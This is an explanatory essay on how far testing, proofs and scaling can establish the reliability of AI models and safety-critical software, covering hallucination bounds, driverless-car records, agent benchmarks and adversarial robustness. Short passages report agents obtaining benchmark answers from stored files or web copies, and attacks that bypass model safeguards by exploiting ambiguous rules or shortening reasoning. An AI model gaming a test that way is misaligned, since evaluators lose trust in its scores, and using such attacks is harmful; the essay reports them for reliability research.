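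A model can be wrong on infinitely many possible inputs and still almost never be wrong in use. Suppose half of the inputs it receives have one character, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. If it fails on every input longer than 30 characters, it fails on infinitely many inputs, but only about once in a billion uses.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that enough data can bring the probability of error arbitrarily close to zero. Their result holds whatever the correct answers are, even if no program could compute them all. The learner in their proof memorizes its training examples and returns an empty answer to everything else. This works because long inputs are rare, and with enough data the learner has seen almost every short input that is likely to come up.

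The amount of data needed is enormous. For an alphabet of 27 characters, with slightly more than 99.5% of inputs at most 20 characters long, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10³⁴ examples to guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. They don't recommend the method, but they show that in the worst case no other learner can succeed with much less data unless it assumes more about the task. A learner also needs advance information about input lengths to know how much data is enough. Without it, the error rate will still eventually fall below the target, but nobody can say when.

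They compare the remaining errors to those in data compression, where engineers accept codes that fail with negligible probability, and concede that what counts as negligible depends on the application. The theorem supports a statistical guarantee under two strict conditions: every training answer must be acceptable, and future inputs must come from the same distribution as the training data.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) rejects the second condition for systems meant to cope with a changing world. For instance, a system might have correctly learned that the capital of China is Chang'an and now be out of date. Xu is also unconvinced by the diagonal argument, because real inputs have a limited length and a large enough table could in principle hold every correct answer. That is true, but with 27 characters there are about 10¹⁴³ strings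 of length 100, so in practice the table could no more be built than the infinite list.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found a reason for errors on ordinary questions. Their result concerns base models, which are language models trained only to predict text from a large collection. These models tend to be calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often things happen. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time.

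A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so it has to have seen each one. The share of birthday statements about people who appear only once in the data estimates how often the next statement will be about someone new. This works because if you remove a statement at random, its subject is missing from the rest exactly when that person appeared once. Any date the model gives for a new person has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A calibrated base model still gives dates for unfamiliar people about as often as real text does, and nearly all of them are wrong.

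Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". In their model of arbitrary facts, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Suppose a model sees a billion birthday statements, 200 million of which concern people who appear only once. Then s is 20% and m is 364, and the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each. A perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18.9% of the answers wrong. This is close to the best possible bound, because a simple algorithm achieves perfect calibration with an error rate just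 under 20%. With only a million statements and the same s, the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7% only because the bound is looser for small samples.

More data reduces these errors only if it reduces the share of facts that appear once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data this share stays roughly constant as the collection grows, because a larger collection also mentions additional obscure people. The bound does not apply to facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday, or to facts that follow from a rule, such as their example 572 < 120523. They see no statistical reason for a model to get rule-based facts wrong.

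Kalai and colleagues explicitly deny having shown that hallucination is inevitable. The δ in the formula allows a model to make fewer errors by being less calibrated. They describe a model that makes no errors because it answers only with a calculator and a database of questions with correct answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

### Declining to answer

Developers train base models further, partly to stop them making things up. Kalai and colleagues think guessing survives this stage because tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, then giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting 9 for a wrong one. A model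 that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it should abstain.

A system that always abstains never says anything false, so the useful measure is how many questions it can safely answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, calls the absence of false answers soundness and the set of questions that get a definite answer coverage. He shows that in some subjects any program must either give false answers or leave some questions without a definite answer, even if it is only expected to answer questions that can be proved one way or the other.

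In a consistent formal theory of whole numbers with addition and multiplication, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. No program can always finish and answer yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, even if it is allowed to abstain on any of the rest. If such a program F existed, logicians could write a statement G that means "F answers no to G". If F answers no, the theory can prove this by retracing F's finite calculation, so G is provable and F should have answered yes. If F answers yes or abstains, the theory can prove that F did not answer no, so G is disprovable and F should have answered no.

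A program can avoid the contradiction if it doesn't have to finish on every question. It searches through all possible proofs, answers when it finds a proof or a disproof, and otherwise runs forever. Adding a time limit turns it back into a program that abstains, and it will miss some answers that have proofs.

The trade-off disappears in simpler subjects. An algorithm can settle every statement about whole numbers that uses only addition and comparison, though Xu and colleagues note that the time this takes grows doubly exponentially with the statement's length. Imamura adds that the existence of such an algorithm doesn't mean a language model will use it.

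A system that abstains too readily avoids errors but isn't very useful. Bowen Xu gives the example of a system whose knowledge includes 1 + 1 = 2 and the rule that doubling a number means adding it to itself, but which answers "I don't know" when asked for twice 1.

### Rice's theorem

Formal verification has its own limit. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or no program has. The theorem covers what programs do with their inputs, not features of their text such as length.

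Correctly comparing two numbers is a property of this kind. Given any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then compares the two numbers correctly. The new program is a correct comparison program exactly when P stops, because otherwise it never answers. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program compares numbers correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For a network of fixed size with finitely many inputs, the obstacle is the amount of computation that checking takes, not Rice's theorem.

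Developers can avoid the obstacle because they need only one program that does the job and that they can prove correct, not a way to decide whether any given program is correct. The comparison program in the first section counts down one step at a time, which makes it easy to prove correct by induction, and its author can write the proof alongside it. The checker then only has to confirm that each of the proof's finitely many steps follows the rules.

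In Imamura's terms, such a checker is sound but has incomplete coverage, since it rejects correct programs that come without a valid proof. The program that begins by running P might be correct, but proving it would require a proof that P stops. Its author can delete the call to P, and the resulting program does the same job and is easy to prove correct. A developer usually can't simplify a trained network this way, because training selects parameters for how well they fit the examples, not for how easy they are to reason about.

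Extra computation can still help find a program that the checker accepts. Chien-Ping Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, tested this on small programs with eight yes-or-no inputs and seven logical operations. The checker tried every input, so it accepted only correct programs. Trying candidates blindly took 1,094 checker calls on average, while a search that skipped candidates inconsistent with earlier counterexamples needed about 10. Both searches could reach the same 2,187 target functions. When the rules allowed changes to only four of the seven operations, just 81 targets had a correct program, so no amount of searching could find one for the rest.

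## What testing and operating records can establish

Most systems have too many possible inputs for a checker to try them all. Without a proof, the main evidence that such a system is correct is how often it has worked so far, in tests or in use. A long enough record can justify a statistical guarantee, but the most demanding uses would need longer records than anyone can collect before deployment.

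### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same small probability p, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does get through them all, a tester can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of p that gave so clean a record less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 10,000 comparisons without an error would have shown that the comparison program's error rate was below 3 in 10,000. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials, and no number of random trials brings it to zero.

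The same rule applies to hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing that a system meets this requirement takes about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one copy and 340 years for a thousand copies.

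The requirement is not excessive, because a system that only just meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official figure left out software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini consider unreasonable when engineers quantify every other risk.

### Attempts to get by with less testing

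Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined several ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. A single copy of the software that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before failing.

Faster testing helps only if inputs are rare in normal use. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so running ten tests a second saves no time.

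Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, removing six faults cut a program's failure probability from near certainty to less than one in a thousand inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but that the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them reduces the failure rate less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Retraining a model on its reported failures probably has the same difficulty.

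Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But some inputs are hard for every team, which can make versions fail together more often. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A long test can't establish independence at the level required either. Butler and Finelli give an example in which versions fail together a thousand times more often than independence implies, yet a hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no shared failure.

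### What other evidence can add

An engineer usually has some reason to trust a system before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with new evidence, to work out how much testing adds. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving t more hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a billion hours without failure, there is therefore only an even chance that a system will run for another billion without failing. Someone who tests a system for a thousand hours and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million without failure must have more or less believed it was that reliable before the test.

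A good record with a particular development method can't justify so strong a belief. If ten out of ten earlier projects succeeded, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. Proof might do better, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that both the proof and its assumptions could be wrong. Johnson and Butler are more favourable to proof in *Design for Validation*, arguing that life-critical computing demands formal mathematical validation and that engineers must design systems to make it tractable. Butler and Finelli's paper is more cautious, since experiments can't show whether verification or voting works better at such low failure rates.

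In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their argument and stand by it, but deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheap computers now allow enormous simulated tests. The main doubt may then be whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the test results is correct.

Evidence that failures are rare is different from evidence that a system has no faults. Someone who is 99% confident that a system has no faults can put the chance of the system ever failing through a fault at 1% or less, however long it runs. If a system instead has a failure rate of one per billion hours, the chance of at least one failure keeps growing with use. A proof therefore has an advantage over a test record even when nobody is certain that the proof and its assumptions are right.

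### How many miles a driverless car needs

The death rate of human drivers is an easier target. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet that drove this far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human rate. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

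The fleet would need to drive far more miles if deaths do occur. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating a true improvement of 20%, also at 95% confidence, it would need 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the cars' safety by test-driving alone before releasing them.

The figure of 275 million miles depends on what counts as a failure. The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead would raise the requirement by about 9%, to 300 million miles. But a national total counts a two-car crash once, while a fleet operator has to count every crash that involves one of its cars. Correcting for this raises the benchmark fatal-crash rate for human drivers and so lowers the mileage required.

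*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like RAND's use a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula, or the 11 billion miles, which would involve about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work. But it matters for a much safer fleet. If the true death rate were 80% below the human one, RAND's approximation would give 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed even with no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with at most two deaths.

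### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over this distance, and Waymo's cars had about 3. Crashes in which an airbag went off fell by 82%, as did those with any reported injury. The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type:

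| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Chance can't explain the difference in serious crashes. A count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, by the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for crash rates. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%.

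The human benchmark uses police records and mileage for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most but doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

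Waymo's researchers did the analysis, but they used crash reports that companies must file with the federal safety regulator and published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

Nobody can yet draw a similar conclusion about deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, so it reports them only together with serious injuries. Its total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it uses a national benchmark that includes freeways and motorcycles. A single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, even if the driverless car was not to blame. For example, CBS News' *Man dies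 after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas, outside the five areas, in which another car hit the man first.

But the fleet is adding about 50 million miles a quarter. Its total was just over 220 million in March 2026, and at that rate it would pass 580 million around the start of 2028. Commercial use is producing the evidence that RAND thought test-driving could not. That evidence still falls far short of the airliner standard, since 271 million miles at 25 miles an hour is about 11 million hours, less than 0.4% of the three billion required.

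### When the calculation no longer applies

All these bounds assume that the system stays the same. Strictly, the count restarts at zero after a software update, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Waymo pools data from all its software versions, which is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect so far but doesn't establish the latest version's failure rate.

An update may also fail to fix the fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the federal regulator is investigating whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every affected car had it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. Evidently, a fleet with a very low rate of serious crashes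 can still repeatedly break an important rule in one kind of situation.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose 10,000 simulated tests consist of 100 traffic situations with 100 small variations each, and the car handles either all the variations of a situation or none. These tests count as only 100 independent trials, so the rule of three gives a bound of 3% on the failure rate, not 0.03%. Cars that share the same software and maps can also fail together, so a thousand cars may not provide a thousand independent trials.

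Distribution shift can invalidate the bound even if the system never changes. Waymo's current cities get little snow, and its published comparison leaves out freeways, so the results may not hold in snow or on freeways.

The average error rate may no longer matter when an adversary chooses the inputs. For example, someone who knows that the strictly-larger program fails on equal numbers can enter an equal pair every time.

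In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list accepts that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because evidence too weak to support a claim under ideal conditions is certainly too weak under real ones.

### Conformal prediction

Test records describe a system's overall error rate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, attaches a statistical guarantee to a model's outputs by letting it return a set of possible answers instead of one. It works with any model, and needs only some labelled examples that the model has not trained on. A common version has four steps:

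1. Choose the acceptable chance of missing the right answer, α.
2. Give each of the n labelled examples a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For each new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

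For example, suppose α is 20% and nine labelled photographs have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60, and the system returns every label with a probability of at least 40%. If the model gives a new photograph a 55% chance of showing a pedestrian, 42% a cyclist and 3% a post, the system returns "pedestrian or cyclist".

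The set contains the right answer with probability at least 80%. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the ten photographs were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten, and in eight cases out of ten it is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model tends to produce larger and less useful sets.

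Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independence, but distribution shift and adversaries can still violate it. With n labelled examples, the lowest α for which the method can set any threshold is 1/(n + 1), so reducing the chance of a miss to one in a billion would take about a billion examples. With fewer, the system would have to return every possible answer.

The 80% is also an average over the inputs and over the choice of labelled examples. Suppose 95% of photographs are taken by day and 5% at night. A system could achieve 90% coverage overall by including the right answer in 94.7% of the daytime sets and none of the night-time ones. Developers can fix this by calibrating separately on night-time photographs, if they think of the distinction and have enough examples. They can't do the same for every individual input, because most inputs in use will be new.

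## How error rates have changed with scale

A test record covers one version of one system. Developers replace their models every few months, so most of the evidence for scaling is about how the error rate changes from one model to the next. The rate has usually fallen, and on some tasks very quickly.

### Tasks that models used to fail

In 2025, György and colleagues collected simple problems that leading language models had failed to solve. Models miscounted, got word problems about siblings wrong, and made mistakes with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 solved only 0.6% of a set of travel-planning problems. György and colleagues add that newer models often fix at least some of the reported failures.

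In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) asked models for the moves that turn one arrangement of toy blocks into another. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, solved 97.8%. When the actions in the same problems had misleading names, o1-preview solved 52.8%, and no ordinary model reached 5%.

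Extra computation removed nearly all the errors from one version of the task but only about half from another version with the same logic. Because of results like this, György and colleagues doubt that the fixes are general. They point out that after earlier fixes, people always found new failures of the same kind. That was the record up to mid-2025, and later models could break the pattern.

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, have also improved. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. In 2024, the best agent solved 21% of the benchmark's hardest tasks. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard now lists the benchmark as solved, after tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But scale was only one cause of the improvement. The same model did far better after researchers changed its scaffold, the software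 that connects a model to its tools, and some of its apparent failures were grading errors.

Models have also improved greatly on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 46.7% correct and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 79.2%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives this 50% horizon as 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than 250 times as long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable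 with its current set of tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

### The scaling-law formula

For language models, the best-known description of the trend is a formula for the loss:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

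In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) modelled loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. They estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. More parameters reduce the second term, and more data reduces the third.

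Halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. With β = 0.28, this is about 12 times as much, or 17 trillion tokens, and the total loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.85. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same experiments and found a β of about 0.37, which lowers the multiple to between six and seven. Even on this more favourable estimate, making the data term a thousand times smaller takes over a hundred million times as much data, and no finite amount makes it zero.

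E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It exists because text is partly unpredictable, and even someone who knew the exact probability of every possible next word would often fail to guess the next word in a novel. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to giving the actual next token a typical probability of about 18%. E is not an error rate. A model with this loss could still do arithmetic perfectly, because the token after "2 + 2 =" is hardly ever in doubt. But it would also reproduce the mistakes in its training text as often as people make them.

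The part of the loss above the floor isn't an error rate either. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a comparison of two equal numbers, and a model assigns the right answer a probability of only 1%. This adds less than 0.000005 to the average loss. A developer watching the loss would never notice, because a model can do well on average and still fail on rare cases.

Task errors can also change much faster than the loss. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability 80%, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds 90% of the time. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this effect to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. A steady decline in loss is a good reason to expect models to solve more tasks, but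 we can't use it to predict which tasks, or when. The formula for loss also leaves out the later stages of training and the computation a model uses while answering, which were responsible for o1-preview's improvement.

### How small errors add up

The same arithmetic lowers an agent's chance of finishing a long task. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, consider an agent that gets each step right with probability 99%. If the errors are independent and the agent can't recover from them, it has a 36.6% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. At 99.9% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 90.5%.

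In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) calculates how often a person would have to check an AI agent's work. For an 80% chance that the agent makes no mistake between checks, the person has to check every 22 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and every 223 steps at 99.9%. Liang repeats the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly the same engineering effort, and concludes that human checking stays proportional to the length of the task. That is true for any fixed error rate, but if each round of effort makes the interval between checks ten times longer, this supports scaling more than Liang allows.

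METR's time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%, and they have not always grown as fast. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, METR's first estimates of the 50% horizon more than doubled, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, while those of the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. These estimates have wide margins of error, and over a longer period the 80% horizon has also grown quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates its doubling time at 4.2 months.

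Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggests a simple model in which an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves every time the task lengthens by the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99% of the time on 14-minute tasks and 99.9% of the time on 83-second tasks.

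METR's 80% horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were less than a third of their 50% horizons, so these figures may be too optimistic. Still, if horizons double every 4.2 months, Ord's model implies that each additional nine of reliability on a task of any given length takes about 14 months. Reliability of 99.9% might therefore be only a few years away, but the model rules out a guarantee, because even a tiny constant risk of failure means that success is never certain.

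### Measuring the reliability of agents

An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks has the same success rate as one that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its attempts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference and several others in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline.

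Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made some of the tools fail and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, and had GPT-4o check the records for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

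The table compares two pairs of older and newer models. The Gemini scores come from the same page as before, and the GPT scores come from the pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The best possible score is 1.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
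| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance with rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Consistency has improved less than accuracy. An agent would score 0.84 for consistent results if it succeeded four times out of five on a quarter of the tasks and always got the same result on each of the others. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of only 0.61 on GAIA, a score that also covers the actions the model takes and the resources it uses.

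Most recent models are better calibrated than older ones, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they succeed. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash is much better calibrated than its predecessor, but its discrimination is much worse. A person deciding which answers to check needs good discrimination.

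Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability does lag behind, but the gap looks smaller when both are measured by their shortfall from a perfect score. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the overall score, which excludes safety, ranges from 0.69 for the weakest agent to 0.87 for the strongest. The shortfall therefore drops by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the error rate of the same two agents drops from 83% to 25%.

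The measurements have needed corrections. The first version of the study, from February 2026, used a faulty formula that gave a consistency of zero to any task on which the five attempts disagreed. The blog post *New Paper* therefore reported scores between 30% and 75%, while the corrected averages are between 55% and 87%. The researchers also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a stored file or from copies on the web, and blocked both. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on the full set and 71.8% on the other 26 tasks. As models improve, mistakes in the answer key will account for a growing share of their apparent errors, and their real errors will become harder to measure.

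Even a perfect score on a test like this only puts an upper limit on how often a model breaks the rules. If Gemini 3.5 Flash broke no rules in 165 independent GAIA tasks, and GPT-4o judged every case correctly, the rule of three would put that limit at about 1.8% with 95% confidence. With 26 tasks, the limit would be about 12%.

Researchers can sometimes extrapolate to failures too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates for each test prompt the probability, often tiny, that a model will give a particular kind of harmful response. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the sample of prompts grows, so the researchers can forecast the highest probabilities among up to a thousand times as many prompts. This could warn a developer that a model with no failures in testing will fail soon after release. The method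 applies only to kinds of failure already defined and to prompts like those in the sample, and it can't show that no other kinds of failure exist.

### Does scale stop attackers?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger language models are not consistently harder to attack unless developers train them to resist, by attacking them and teaching them the right responses. Larger models needed fewer example attacks for this training, but more computation. Attackers also succeeded more often when they used more computation, and in these experiments extra computation helped attackers more than defenders. The researchers thought the balance might eventually favour defenders with very large models.

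Letting a model reason for longer makes it harder to attack in some cases. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues attacked OpenAI's reasoning models while varying how long the models reasoned before answering. For many of the attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased, even without special training. The rate did not fall reliably when the rules were ambiguous, because an attacker could find an interpretation that made the harmful request seem acceptable. Some attacks also worked by getting the model to reason for less time.

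Go provides a cleaner test, because its rules are exact and the best programs play far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, in more than 97% of games. Amateurs can defeat this opponent. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards circular groups of stones, which KataGo misjudges. Letting KataGo search further ahead made the attack less effective but did not stop it.

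In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: training on positions built to resemble the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these protected against known attacks, but newly trained opponents defeated all three, mostly with variations on the circular group. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, and its average results had not revealed the weakness.

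### Voting over small steps

There is a way to make long tasks more reliable without a better model. A system can put the same step to several models, or several times to one, and take the most common answer. Patel and colleagues, who work for Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, give the formula for n independent votes when each is wrong with probability p. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes agree, the majority is wrong with probability

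Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k votes are wrong. With five votes and p = 5%, this comes to about 0.12%. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 89%.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, language models had gone wrong within a few hundred moves.

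The system requests one move at a time, each from a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The model receives the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these tend to come from confused reasoning, and keeps sampling until one answer has three more votes than any other. It completed the whole puzzle without an error.

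The mathematics is the same as for a gambler who plays until either they or their opponent is k games ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

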